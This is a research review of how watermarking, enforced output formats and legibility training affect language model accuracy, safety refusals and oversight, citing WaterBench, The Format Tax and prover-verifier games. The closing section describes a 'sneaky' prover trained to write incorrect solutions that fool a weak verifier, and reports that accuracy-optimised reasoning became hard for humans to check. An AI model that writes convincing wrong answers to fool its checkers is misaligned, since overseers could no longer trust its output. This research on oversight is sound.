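A watermark's settings are a poor guide to how easy it is to detect. *WaterBench* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) therefore adjusted four green-list schemes until the detector caught the same share of marked texts before comparing quality. It tested Llama-2-7B-chat and InternLM-7B, a Chinese open model, at two watermark strengths, set to give average detection rates of 95% and 70% across nine tasks.

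On Llama 2, the worst scheme at 70% watermark strength had an average quality score of 14.5, and the best scheme at 95% had 11.2. A researcher who compared these two scores without matching the strengths would have ranked the schemes in the wrong order.

The figure that people quote from *WaterBench*, a fall of over 96% under a GPT-4 judge, comes from one task, in which models follow open-ended instructions such as naming actors who started on Broadway. GPT-4 compared each response with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the share of comparisons that the tested model won. The table shows Llama 2's results at both watermark strengths.

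| Watermark on Llama 2 | Caught, weaker strength | Contests won | Caught, stronger strength | Contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 54.7% | | 54.7% |
| Green list with a bonus | 95.4% | 19.0% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Green list with a revised key function | 94.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Red tokens banned | 96.5% | 17.3% | 100% | 1.1% |
| One fixed green list | 93.4% | 4.1% | 99.6% | 0.2% |

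The model's win rate fell from 54.7% to 1.1%, a relative drop of 98%. This drop does not measure how much ability the model lost or how many of its answers were useless, because a model whose answers are always slightly worse than its rival's would also win nothing. On the tasks that Tu and colleagues scored against reference answers, the same model's scores fell by between 24% and 76% at the same watermark strength, which is still severe.

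The stronger setting was also far stronger than necessary for open-ended instructions. The 95% detection target is an average over all nine tasks, and some of them have reference answers of two or three words, which give a detector almost nothing to count. To detect the watermark on those tasks, Tu and colleagues had to strengthen it on all nine. On open-ended instructions, the weaker setting already achieved about 95% detection. The stronger one added about five percentage points and removed nearly all the remaining wins.

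Three people checked GPT-4's verdicts on 100 responses from each version of Llama 2 and mostly agreed with it. They checked only the weaker strength, so their votes support a loss of about two thirds for most of the schemes but do not directly test the 96%. Ajith and colleagues also object that many combinations of green-list size and bonus give the same detection rate. Tu and colleagues did not look for the combination that harms the text least, which they list as a limitation. The *WaterBench* losses are therefore probably larger than a careful developer would see at the same detection rate.

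### Why some tasks suffer more

Ajith and colleagues searched for the least harmful combination at their moderate watermark strength. The share of its advantage over chance that the model loses depends on how a task turns probabilities into an answer.

In classification, a single token decides the result, and under any one key the watermark biases the answer to every question the same way. The average loss was 10–20% under the standard green list, but results varied widely between keys. For OPT-6.8B, a quarter of the vocabulary was green, so a key had a 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%, chance of making one label green and the other red in the direction that hurts accuracy. Under those keys, the model did no better than guessing on a set of yes/no questions.

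Watermarking does much less harm on multiple-choice questions with long options. The model's choice is the option it gives the highest probability, and the options in the two tests averaged 34 and 17 words. Over that many words, each option gets a similar share of green tokens, so the watermark shifts the options' probabilities by similar amounts and rarely changes their ranking. Losses were usually 5–10%, but reached as much as 15% when the model had to write a short answer about a passage, although greedy decoding kept the watermark from changing many of those answers.

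BLEU scores for translation fell only 5–10% under the standard green list. A translator can usually choose between several good wordings, and a long text has many places where the watermark can change a word without harm. One wrong name or number in a paragraph also barely changes the BLEU score, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference. Ajith and colleagues found occasional factual errors when they read the marked translations.

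A watermark can change fewer tokens harmlessly in code than in prose. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a loop that sums an array as their example of text whose first few tokens nearly determine the rest, and one wrong symbol can stop a program from working. *WaterBench* offers some evidence, though it pools code completion with questions that require combining several documents. At the weaker watermark strength, three of the four schemes lowered Llama 2's score on long-form questions by about 9%, and the detector identified practically every watermarked answer. On the pooled code and reasoning tasks, the same three lowered its score by 33–45%, and the detector identified only about 40% of the answers. Short answers explain some of the poor detection, but greater damage and a weaker watermark are what the theory predicts for low-entropy text. The code score measured how closely a completion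 resembled the original line, not whether the program still ran, which other researchers test by executing it.

Ajith and colleagues suggest that stronger models may lose less. Under the standard green list, LLaMA-7B kept 92% of its average score, the larger LLaMA-13B kept 94% and the newer Llama-2-7B kept 93%. These differences are small, and the larger and newer models lost more on a reading comprehension test that requires arithmetic or comparison over a passage, where the three models kept 86%, 81% and 79%. The effect of model strength matters because outsiders can't change how a closed model draws its tokens, so nearly all laboratory evidence comes from open models. Google, which controls its own models, has tested a watermark on live Gemini traffic.

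### Adapting the strength token by token

If most of the harm comes from tokens where the model has little choice, a watermark could be weaker on those tokens. Wang and colleagues built *MorphMark* on this idea. Before each token, the system adds up the probability of all green-list tokens. If the total is below a threshold, the watermark has almost no effect. Above the threshold, it moves a share of the red tokens' probability to green tokens, in proportion to the green total.

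This example applies the system to the earlier sentence about a company's profit, with an invented threshold of 0.1 and growth factor of 1. If "big" and "vast" are green, they start with 25% of the probability. The system moves a quarter of the remaining 75% to them, which brings them to 44%, whereas a constant bonus of 2 brought them to 71%. If "large" and "big" are green, they start with 80% and end with 96%, about the same as with the constant bonus. In the chemical formula, the green tokens have only 0.5%, which is below the threshold, so the right symbol keeps its probability.

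*TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival watermark, describes *MorphMark* as less distorting than a plain green list but not distortion-free. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a simpler related method, which leaves a token unmarked when the entropy of the next-token distribution is below a threshold.

Any gain must be weighed against the weaker trace. The rule is equivalent to a green-list bonus of 0.85 in the first case above and 1.8 in the second. Cai and colleagues proved that a constant bonus produces a given number of green tokens with the least KL divergence, so varying the bonus within a response is inefficient by that measure. Varying it can still be better if a few forced errors do most of the harm. The rule also doesn't fix the problem with classification. If "Yes" is green with a probability of 45% and "No" is red with 55%, the same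 settings raise "Yes" to 70% and flip the answer.

### Refusals and truthfulness

Whether a model refuses a request often depends on the first few words of its response, so a small shift there could change how safe or cautious the model is. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) tested this in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, using seven open models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. They compared the green list with the Gumbel watermark, Aaronson's method of replacing the random draw.

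Watermarking reduced the truthfulness of all four models in the main experiment. The models answered questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite answers based on popular misconceptions, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers. The green-list watermark reduced truthfulness more than the Gumbel watermark did.

Watermarking made some models refuse more often and others less. To count false refusals, Verma and colleagues used harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). False refusals by Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini rose by 14.2% with the green list and by 43.5% with the Gumbel watermark. The model also gave fewer unsafe answers to harmful requests, so a test using only those requests would have shown an improvement. Alibaba's Qwen2-7B made 7.0% and 9.1% fewer false refusals, respectively, and gave slightly more unsafe answers. Llama-3.1-8B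 and Mistral-7B kept nearly the same rate of false refusals but became less safe.

The Gumbel watermark changed refusals more than the green list did, which is odd because it preserves the model's output probabilities on average over keys. Verma and colleagues point out that it still restricts the randomness of each draw, and so changes which response a user gets. The effect probably arises at the first word of the response. Chat systems end every prompt with the same few tokens, so a scheme that takes its random numbers from the preceding tokens will use the same numbers for the first word of every response, as long as the key stays the same. If those numbers favour "I" (as in "I can't help with that") over "Sure", they do so for every question. As with classification, researchers who test only a few keys would mistake the effect of those keys for a property of the watermark.

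The effect also depends on sampling temperature. These tests used 1.0, but Verma and colleagues saw appreciable degradation only above 0.6 and give about 0.7 as typical of deployed systems, so users would probably see a smaller effect. Larger models were not consistently less affected; within the Qwen2.5 family, they were less sensitive to the green list on safety but more sensitive to the Gumbel watermark.

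To remedy this, Verma and colleagues generate two to four watermarked responses and keep the one that a separate model, trained to score helpfulness and safety, rates highest. With four responses, all four main models were at least as truthful as they were without the watermark, and detection hardly changed. To get different responses from the Gumbel watermark under a fixed key, they first had to restore some randomness, so the watermark was no longer distortion-free.

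The comparison makes the watermark look better than it should, however, because the unmarked model had only one attempt. Choosing the best of several responses would very likely have improved its output too. The experiment does show that a developer can recover the lost quality by generating two to four times as much text and scoring the responses, which replaces the loss of quality with extra computing.

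### Medical text

Medical writing contains low-entropy words, and mistakes in it can have serious consequences. Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, tested five watermarks on 11 language models and 7 vision-language models, which read images as well as text. The language models answered 2,000 four-option questions from United States medical licensing exams, and the vision-language models answered 2,000 five-option questions with scans, slides or diagrams. All the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an answer. For the detailed audits, Rieff and colleagues set each watermark to the lowest strength at which the detector caught 99% of marked responses while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones.

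Watermarking did not measurably reduce the share of correct choices for most combinations of model and watermark. Llama-3.1-70B scored 91.0% without a watermark and 90.4% with a green-list bonus of 4. One exception was OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model of the same size, which fell from 73.8% to 54.9% with a bonus of 5. Perplexity did not predict these losses in accuracy. It rose clearly for one model that lost no accuracy, and only moderately for another that lost 31 percentage points.

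Reasoning was worse in the watermarked responses, even when the chosen option was correct. Gemini 3 Flash listed the errors in each response without being told whether it was watermarked or which option was correct. For Phi-4-14B under SynthID, the share of responses with the right choice and at least one error in the reasoning rose from 11.4% to 26.3%, while accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. Watermarked responses referred to "plutonium channels" where the unwatermarked ones had potassium channels, called the stomach drug pantoprazole "pentaprazole", and recommended "naftifloxacin", an antibiotic that doesn't exist. Readers need medical knowledge to notice some of these errors, and a score based only on the chosen letter doesn't detect any of them.

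In the models behind their main claims, Rieff and colleagues found that watermarking increased fabricated medical entities by up to 39.2 per 100 questions. The paper's introduction gives this figure in percentage points, but it is a count, and one response can contain several fabricated entities. The increase of 39.2 occurred in Lingshu-7B, a small medical model that started from 1.5 per 100 and answered 23.9% of the five-option questions correctly, where guessing would give 20%. The next largest increase was 13.7. For Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-4-31B under the same watermark, the increases were 0.2 and 0.8. BioMistral-7B had an increase of 153 per 100, but was left out of the main claims because it followed the answer format badly.

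The watermark in that test was also stronger than usual. SynthID normally compares two candidate tokens per match in its tournament, which keeps it distortion-free. To reach 99% detection on Lingshu-7B, Rieff and colleagues needed five candidates per match, and that version is not distortion-free. On Phi-4-14B, the rate of confident errors among responses with the right choice stayed near 13.7% while detection rose from 48% to 84%, then reached 19.1% at 97% detection and 25.0% at 99%. A provider that could accept 85% detection on a single response would avoid most of the damage that SynthID did here. The green list, by contrast, did steadily more harm as detection improved.

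DipMark, a distortion-free method related to the green list, appeared to reduce capability the least in the audits. The comparison was unequal, however, because Rieff and colleagues ran DipMark at one fixed setting, which never reached 99% detection. On Phi-4-14B, detection reached 60%.

Another headline finding lacks a control. When the marked and unmarked responses both chose the right answer, up to about 40% of the pairs relied on mutually exclusive diagnoses. Two unmarked responses to the same question would also sometimes disagree, but the paper's results don't show how often. Ordinary randomness may account for much of the disagreement, since 35% of these pairs conflicted on MedGemma-4B even with DipMark, which otherwise changed very little.

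The automatic judge agreed fairly well with a physician who annotated 650 of the same items without knowing which were watermarked. Their agreement was 0.75 on whether a response contained fabricated entities, but only 0.42 on whether it misused real terms, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The count of invented drugs and bacteria is therefore more reliable than the count of misused terms. These results all come from exam questions. In a long consultation, each watermarked response becomes part of the next prompt, and nobody yet knows whether the errors build up or fade.

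### Marking the reasoning or only the answer

Providers of reasoning models usually hide the chain of thought, so they could watermark the whole output or only the final answer. Rieff and colleagues tried both, using a green-list watermark on four open reasoning models. The contrast between the two approaches is clearest with Qwen-3.5-27B. All detection figures cover only the final answer.

| Watermark on Qwen-3.5-27B | Accuracy | Answers caught | Average length in characters |
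|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | | 13,258 |
| Answer only, bonus 3 | 94.5% | 97.5% | 13,285 |
| Whole output, bonus 3 | 94.0% | 99.0% | 14,976 |
| Answer only, bonus 5 | 94.1% | 98.8% | 13,743 |
| Whole output, bonus 5 | 77.1% | 99.5% | 18,019 |

Qwen's fall to 77.1% is unusual, since the other three models lost only 1.5 to 2.5 points when the strongest watermark covered the whole output. But with a bonus of 5 on the whole output, the average length of all four models' responses grew by 36% to 69%, because the models kept returning to points they had already settled, such as whether a patient's calcium was normal. Longer responses take more computing and time even where accuracy holds. The repetition may also explain part of Qwen's drop, because a response that repeats itself until it hits the length limit never gives an answer.

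Watermarking only the answer avoided nearly all of this, and the judge found the reasoning as good as it was without a watermark. Rieff and colleagues call the option "essentially free", which is slightly too generous, because a bonus of 5 on the answer alone lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by 1.5 points. The detector also caught 92.4% of the model's answers, compared with 99.7% when the watermark covered everything. This is still a good trade-off for a provider that hides the reasoning, because users never receive the unmarked part. But a provider that publishes the reasoning so that others can check it would release text that cannot be traced by the watermark.

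## Experiments on required formats and constrained decoding

A developer can apply a required format, like a watermark, to everything the model writes or only to the final answer. Most early experiments applied it to everything, with the reasoning and the answer in separate fields of one JSON object. Their results were contradictory, and researchers took about two years to work out why.

### A reported loss and a rebuttal

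*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on reasoning problems in free text and in structured formats. The problems were school mathematics from the GSM8K dataset, puzzles that involve joining the last letters of several names, and puzzles about who holds what after a series of swaps. On GSM8K, asking for JSON cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 76.6% to 49.3% and Llama-3-8B's from 74.7% to 48.9%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%. Each figure is an average over nine wordings of the prompt.

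Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku fell furthest, from 86.5% to 23.4%. The parser failed on 60% of its JSON answers, so most of that fall probably came from broken JSON rather than bad arithmetic. Broken JSON doesn't explain every drop, though. Llama-3-8B fell from 70.1% to 28.0% on the last-letter puzzle, where only 0.15% of its answers failed to parse.

The lowest scores on that puzzle came from JSON mode, an API setting meant to make the model return valid JSON. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 1.8% of the last-letter puzzles right in this mode. Tam and colleagues found that every response put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model gave its answer before working through the puzzle.

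Required formats often helped on classification tasks. When Gemini 1.5 Flash had to choose one of 49 diagnoses for a patient, its accuracy rose from 41.6% in free text to 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers prevented mistakes in choosing one.

The company .txt, which makes the constrained-decoding library Outlines, published a detailed reply the same year, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. The company had a commercial reason to dispute the findings, but its objections can be checked against the data. Kurt points out that the JSON-mode prompt for the last-letter puzzle told the model to use "the tool" but did not say which tool, mention JSON or list the fields.

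Kurt also objects to Tam and colleagues' use of Claude 3 Haiku to find the final answer in each free-text response. He scored one set of their recorded Llama-3-8B responses in three ways. A strict search pattern gave 35%, Claude gave 57%, and a handful of more flexible patterns gave 61%. The method of finding the answer could therefore change the score for identical text by up to 26 points.

Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks with better prompts and found that structure raised scores slightly, from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on last letters and from 41% to 44% on swaps. In the last-letter test, both versions asked for JSON and only the decoder differed, whereas Tam and colleagues had mostly changed what the prompt asked for. Both results could be right, because asking for JSON might lower scores even if enforcing it does not. The last-letter test had only 150 questions, so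 the four-point rise is six answers, which chance could easily produce.

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested four open-source decoders on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using Kurt's prompts. Every decoder scored at least as high as the unconstrained model on all three tasks, with gains of at most 3.7 points. The best scores came from Guidance, a library whose project also hosts the benchmark. Like Kurt's last-letter test, this experiment tested the decoder's effect on one small model and did not measure whether asking for JSON had itself lowered scores.

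### Testing the request and the decoder separately

Lee and colleagues designed *The Format Tax* to separate these two effects. They tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed models accessed through an API. The formats were JSON, XML (which marks each part with named tags), Markdown (plain text with simple symbols for headings and lists) and LaTeX (a typesetting language for scientific documents). They tested reasoning on 500 competition math problems (MATH-500), 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and 500 logic puzzles from ZebraLogic, and they tested writing on 500 tasks from WritingBench.

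Lee and colleagues tested each model in three ways. In the first, the prompt did not mention a format and the model answered in free text. In the second, the prompt asked for the format and showed its grammar, some examples or both, but the decoder sampled freely. The third used the same prompt as the second, with a grammar that blocked invalid tokens. The drop in performance from the first to the second comes from asking for the format, and any further drop in the third comes from constraining the decoder.

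The table shows this for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, when the prompt contained both the JSON grammar and examples.

| Qwen3-32B | Free text | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 52.0% | 43.4% | 45.9% |
| Mathematics | 84.4% | 79.1% | 74.6% |
| Logic puzzles | 64.8% | 58.4% | 57.2% |

Requesting the format lowered scores by 5.3 to 8.6 points. Enforcing it lowered the mathematics score by another 4.5 points and the puzzle score by another 1.2, but raised the science score by 2.5 points, or about five questions. Averaged over all benchmarks, formats and prompts, this model's score fell by 5.8 points without enforcement and 8.0 with it.

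The averages for all six open models were, as noted earlier, 3.9 points for the request and 1.6 for the decoder. Lee and colleagues also tested 144 combinations of model, benchmark, format and decoder setting for statistical significance. Scores changed significantly in 76 of them, where chance alone would produce about seven, and 72 of those changes were losses. The losses were most consistent in mathematics, where scores fell significantly in 40 of 48 combinations. On the science questions, scores changed significantly in only 7 of 48, partly because 198 questions are too few to detect a small difference.

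Kurt had blamed poor prompts for the original losses, but in these tests most of the loss remained even when the prompt showed the grammar and worked examples. The tests gave more support to Kurt's objection about scoring. Lee and colleagues first scored the mathematics problems with a fixed extraction program, which missed correct answers inside unfamiliar markup, and measured an average loss of 10.1 points. When a language model compared each response with the correct answer instead, the loss was 6.6 points, so the scoring had caused about a third of the loss first measured.

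The remaining loss may come from shorter reasoning. In 71% of the paired responses, the structured version was shorter than the free-text one. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the format shortened or lengthened the response the most, and at those extremes more than 40% of them did. This is only a correlation, and responses to hard questions may both vary more in length and be less reliable. Each model also answered each question only once, with random sampling, so some answers would have changed anyway.

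Asking for LaTeX also made the writing worse. The judge, GPT-5.2, gave Qwen3-32B's free-text documents an average score of 56.7% and scored its LaTeX documents 6.8 points lower. The gap was 7.8 points with the markup removed, so the markup's appearance alone does not explain the lower scores. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, removing the markup narrowed the gap from 13.7 to 10.1 points, so appearance may explain part of that gap.

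### Models that lose little or nothing

When a format was requested but no grammar was enforced, three of the four closed models did as well as they did without a format, or slightly better. The average change was +1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and +2.5 for both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. The average score of GPT-5 nano, an older model, fell by 5.2 points.

Most of the gains came from the logic puzzles, where GPT-5.4 nano improved by 13.5 points in JSON. Lee and colleagues read a sample of puzzles that GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast solved only in a structured format, and found that the free-text failures were mostly real reasoning errors. The template seems to have made these models work through the clues more carefully. Their free-text answers therefore didn't show the best they could do on those puzzles, and a better free-text prompt might have removed the gain. On science and mathematics,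 the changes were mostly close to zero.

Enforcing an XML grammar cut GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score from 88.9% in free text to 29.5%. Its responses shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforcing JSON caused no similar drop, so a developer who tested the model only in JSON would not have discovered the problem. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same XML prompt and grammar. Lee and colleagues think that OpenAI trained the newer model for structured output mainly in JSON and that the skill did not carry over to XML.

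Training may also create the problem. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with models also trained to follow instructions. Across 11 models, constrained decoding often helped base models and often hurt instruction-tuned ones on text-generation tasks. They suggest that current instruction tuning may weaken a model's ability to produce structured output, and that developers should include format constraints in training. Such training could explain the closed models' robustness, but so could scale or other training, and outsiders can't tell which.

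*Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (2026) argues against inferring an effect directly from a difference in scores. It tests which of five causal diagrams of the instruction, the output format and the model's response fits the data. These include diagrams where the format influences the response, where the instruction does, and where neither does. GPT-4o's raw scores rose, fell or stayed level under structured output, but the causal analysis found no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. In three of the other five, the effect depended on the wording of the instruction. *Navigating the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (2025) takes the same approach and criticises earlier work for using prompts that were not comparable across formats, much as Kurt did.

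These results are compatible with *The Format Tax*, which found consistent losses only in open models, because GPT-4o is a closed model. The analysis also assumes a particular relationship between the variables, and failing to find an effect in a scenario does not prove that the effect is zero. The same study reports that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. That fits the evidence below that models lose less when they can reason before they format.

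### Why enforcement can look harmful or helpful

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, October 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on the same prompts, with and without the decoder enforcing the format. The models did as well or better with enforcement in every comparison, whereas Lee and colleagues had found a small average loss.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the two groups scored invalid JSON. Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers in JSON that failed to parse, whereas Nguyen and colleagues counted them as wrong. Under Nguyen and colleagues' rule, enforcing the grammar can rarely lower the score. In most of their tests the model always picked the most probable token, so if it would have written valid JSON anyway, enforcement doesn't change the answer. If it would have written invalid JSON, the answer already counted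 as wrong, so enforcement can only help. Nguyen and colleagues prove a version of this for final answers when the reasoning before them is fixed.

The strict scoring rule produced some large gains. Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, rose from 0% to 86.7% on GSM8K when the grammar was enforced, because the parser had accepted only 0.2% of the model's answers without enforcement. The rule rejects even valid JSON if it is inside a Markdown code block, which many developers would accept.

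The strict scoring rule is more relevant to oversight, because an automatic checker may have to reject broken JSON. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, enforcing the format raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy under their more lenient scoring fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. For an overseer that must reject invalid outputs, the gain in validity would far outweigh the loss in accuracy.

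A grammar can also restrict the content of an answer. Nguyen and colleagues required answers to the last-letter puzzle to contain exactly four letters, because each puzzle had four names. When Llama-3-8B reasoned freely before giving a JSON answer, it scored 53.6% with only JSON enforced and 71.0% with the four-letter rule added. Part of that gain came from removing spaces, such as turning "h e n e" into "hene", which a few lines of code could also do. In other cases, the rule made the model include a letter that it had found in its reasoning but otherwise left out of the answer.

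The rule helps because it excludes only wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues ran a small test of a rule that excluded right answers. They asked four models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", but the decoder blocked both words and allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. The prompt still asked for the blocked words, so accuracy might fall less if a developer also changed the prompt to match the allowed ones.

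The same problem is larger for code, because a grammar rarely matches a real programming language exactly. *Language Models Need Some Space* reports that decoders strict enough to exclude every invalid program also reject some valid ones, which can significantly reduce a model's ability to write code that does what the user wanted.

### Letting the model reason before it formats

If most of the loss comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, separating them should recover it. The simplest way is to have the model reformat its free-text answer in a second pass. Lee and colleagues found that two passes significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons, by 6.8 points on average, and significantly worsened it in two. On the three reasoning benchmarks, Qwen3-32B went from an average of 6 to 7 points below free text to 1 to 2 points above it. The second prompt repeated the question,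 so the model may have corrected some of its mistakes while reformatting. The extra pass roughly doubles the number of tokens.

A reasoning model can do the same in one response by working through the problem in a hidden chain of thought before it writes the formatted answer. This thinking improved accuracy in 43 of 72 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average, but worsened it in 11, mostly on logic puzzles. The models did a similar amount of thinking on a question whether or not the prompt asked for a format, and at most 3% of the sentences in their thinking mentioned formatting. On the writing tasks, thinking did not prevent formatted output from scoring lower. Qwen3-32B's LaTeX documents scored 8.4 points below free text with thinking and 6.8 points below without it.

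Neither method guarantees valid output unless the developer also enforces a grammar at the end. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* combines the two by letting the model write an unrestricted draft and then converting it into the required format.

CRANE, a decoder by Banerjee and colleagues, enforces the grammar only between special markers, so the model can reason freely and give its formatted answer in one response. One test problem asks for a formula for the price of hiring a vehicle when some hours are free, the first paid hour has a set price, and later hours cost a multiple of that price. With the grammar enforced from the start and no reasoning, the model wrote a valid formula that charged for the free hours. With free reasoning and no grammar, it wrote a formula that was not valid code. With CRANE, its formula was valid and correct. Banerjee and colleagues report gains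 of up to 10 points over both constrained and unconstrained decoding on benchmarks of symbolic mathematics and logic.

*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes In-Writing, a method that needs no markers around the answer. The model writes freely until it produces the token that would normally end its response. Instead of ending generation there, the system switches on the grammar, and the model writes its answer again as JSON. An earlier setting also switched on the grammar whenever the model wrote an opening brace, which could cut the reasoning short.

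Nguyen and colleagues report gains of up to 27% over free text, though some entries in their results are larger. On last letters, Gemma-2-9B rose from 9.3% to 58.4%. Nearly all of that rise came from finding the answer in the text, since the score reached 56.8% when a larger model read the answers from the free-text responses, with no new reasoning. Their constrained decoding scores for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B also match those Tam and colleagues reported for prompts that requested JSON without enforcing it, so these scores don't measure the effect of constrained decoding.

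The group's October paper is a fairer comparison because it enforced the answer's format and length in every version. The table shows results for a harder last-letter puzzle with eight names.

| Model | Reasoning inside JSON | Free reasoning, then a second pass | In-Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 19.1% | 27.5% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.6% | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.1% | 59.6% | 64.8% |
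| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.7% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.1% | not tested | 83.9% |

In-Writing did best for all five models, but its advantage over reasoning inside JSON was only 2.8 points for the largest model. It added fewer than 15 tokens to a response. However, the puzzle is artificial, and the JSON had only one or two fields. Nguyen et al. and Lee et al. both leave open how well models handle hard reasoning and complicated formats together.

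Enforcing a format doesn't have to slow a model down. On five sets of JSON schemas, Geng and colleagues measured 15 to 17 milliseconds per token for an unconstrained model and 6 to 10 milliseconds with Guidance, a constrained-decoding tool. A schema often leaves only one possible continuation, such as the name of the next field, and Guidance inserts that text without running the model. Outlines, another such tool, took 30 to 47 milliseconds per token, after several seconds of preparation for each schema.

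### What an automatic checker gains

A developer can therefore make an AI agent's final actions machine-readable with almost no loss of accuracy by letting the agent reason freely and enforcing a format only at the end. A program can then check the actions, but the reasoning remains ordinary prose, which a person or another model has to interpret.

Putting the reasoning inside the JSON object would not change this. In nearly all these experiments, the reasoning field was a plain string that could hold almost any text. A program can find where the reasoning starts and ends but cannot check what it means, so the developer would lose accuracy and gain almost nothing for oversight. Breaking the reasoning into fields that a program could check, such as one for each assumption or intermediate result, would help an overseer more, but these experiments did not measure how that would affect accuracy.

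An answer can follow the required schema and still be wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) identifies this as the main danger for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, which may use much of their limited capacity on following the schema. Software can detect broken JSON, but it will accept a payment record with the right fields and the wrong amount unless the amount breaks a specific rule.

The check also depends on how well the decoder enforces the format. Geng and colleagues ran four open-source decoders on the official tests for JSON Schema, a language for specifying JSON formats. XGrammar allowed output that broke the schema in 38 of the 45 test categories, and Guidance did so in one. With a small Llama model, the best decoder produced valid output for only 41% of real schemas with 100 to 500 fields. OpenAI's system accepted just 9% of those schemas, but all the output it produced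 for them was valid. An overseer who relies on a complicated schema should therefore validate each output with a separate program, even when the decoder is supposed to guarantee valid output.

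## Experiments on keeping a model's reasoning readable

An overseer who wants to know why a model acted has to read its reasoning, whatever format the answer takes. Keeping that reasoning readable can disadvantage a developer in three ways. Training a model to write clearly may lower its accuracy, longer reasoning takes more computing, and leaving the reasoning at full length gives up the money and time that shortening it would save. Researchers have used the word "tax" for both lost accuracy and extra computing, which are easy to confuse as a result. Lost accuracy means worse answers for users, while a model that uses more computing can give them the same answers at a higher price.

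### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much accuracy a model loses on grade-school mathematics when it is trained to write legible solutions, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors given 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's short account of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

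To keep the solutions checkable, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model in a game with a much smaller one. The large model is the prover, which writes solutions. The small model is the verifier, which scores how likely each solution is to be correct, and it typically had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round goes as follows:

1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions to problems with known answers, and learns to score the correct ones higher.
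2. The prover gets different problems, with an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it.
3. The prover's new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the training data for the next round's verifier. Both models then restart from their original weights.

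A trick that fools one verifier therefore tends to fail against the next. The sneaky prover has to find subtler errors, and the helpful prover has to write solutions that a weak reader can tell apart from the sneaky prover's. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when the helpful prover is always correct and convincing and no incorrect solution can fool the verifier, though real models only approximate this.

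By the end of training, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as they had judged the starting model's, and the prover solved substantially more problems than the starting model. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. According to OpenAI's short account, the game achieved half the improvement of training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Together, these figures would mean that the starting model solved about 40%.

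The 20-point loss of accuracy depends partly on how Kirchner and colleagues designed the game. The version that worked best penalized any solution that the verifier scored at or below its group's average, even if it was correct, and this probably reduced accuracy somewhat. They also tried a reward that put correctness first, but then fooling the verifier didn't get consistently harder for the sneaky prover from round to round. The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate but hard-to-read solutions, and one with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute led to weak provers whose solutions were also hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better training settings would have helped in both cases.

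Kim and Lee suggest another possible cause: the prover had no private space to work, so it had to solve the problem and write a checkable proof in the same text, much as the models in the early JSON experiments had to reason and format at once. Kim and Lee separated the two jobs by training one model, the solver, only for correctness, and a second, the translator, to rewrite each solution in a form that a small verifier could check while keeping the solver's answer.

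| Model, based on Llama-2-7B-chat | Accuracy on grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

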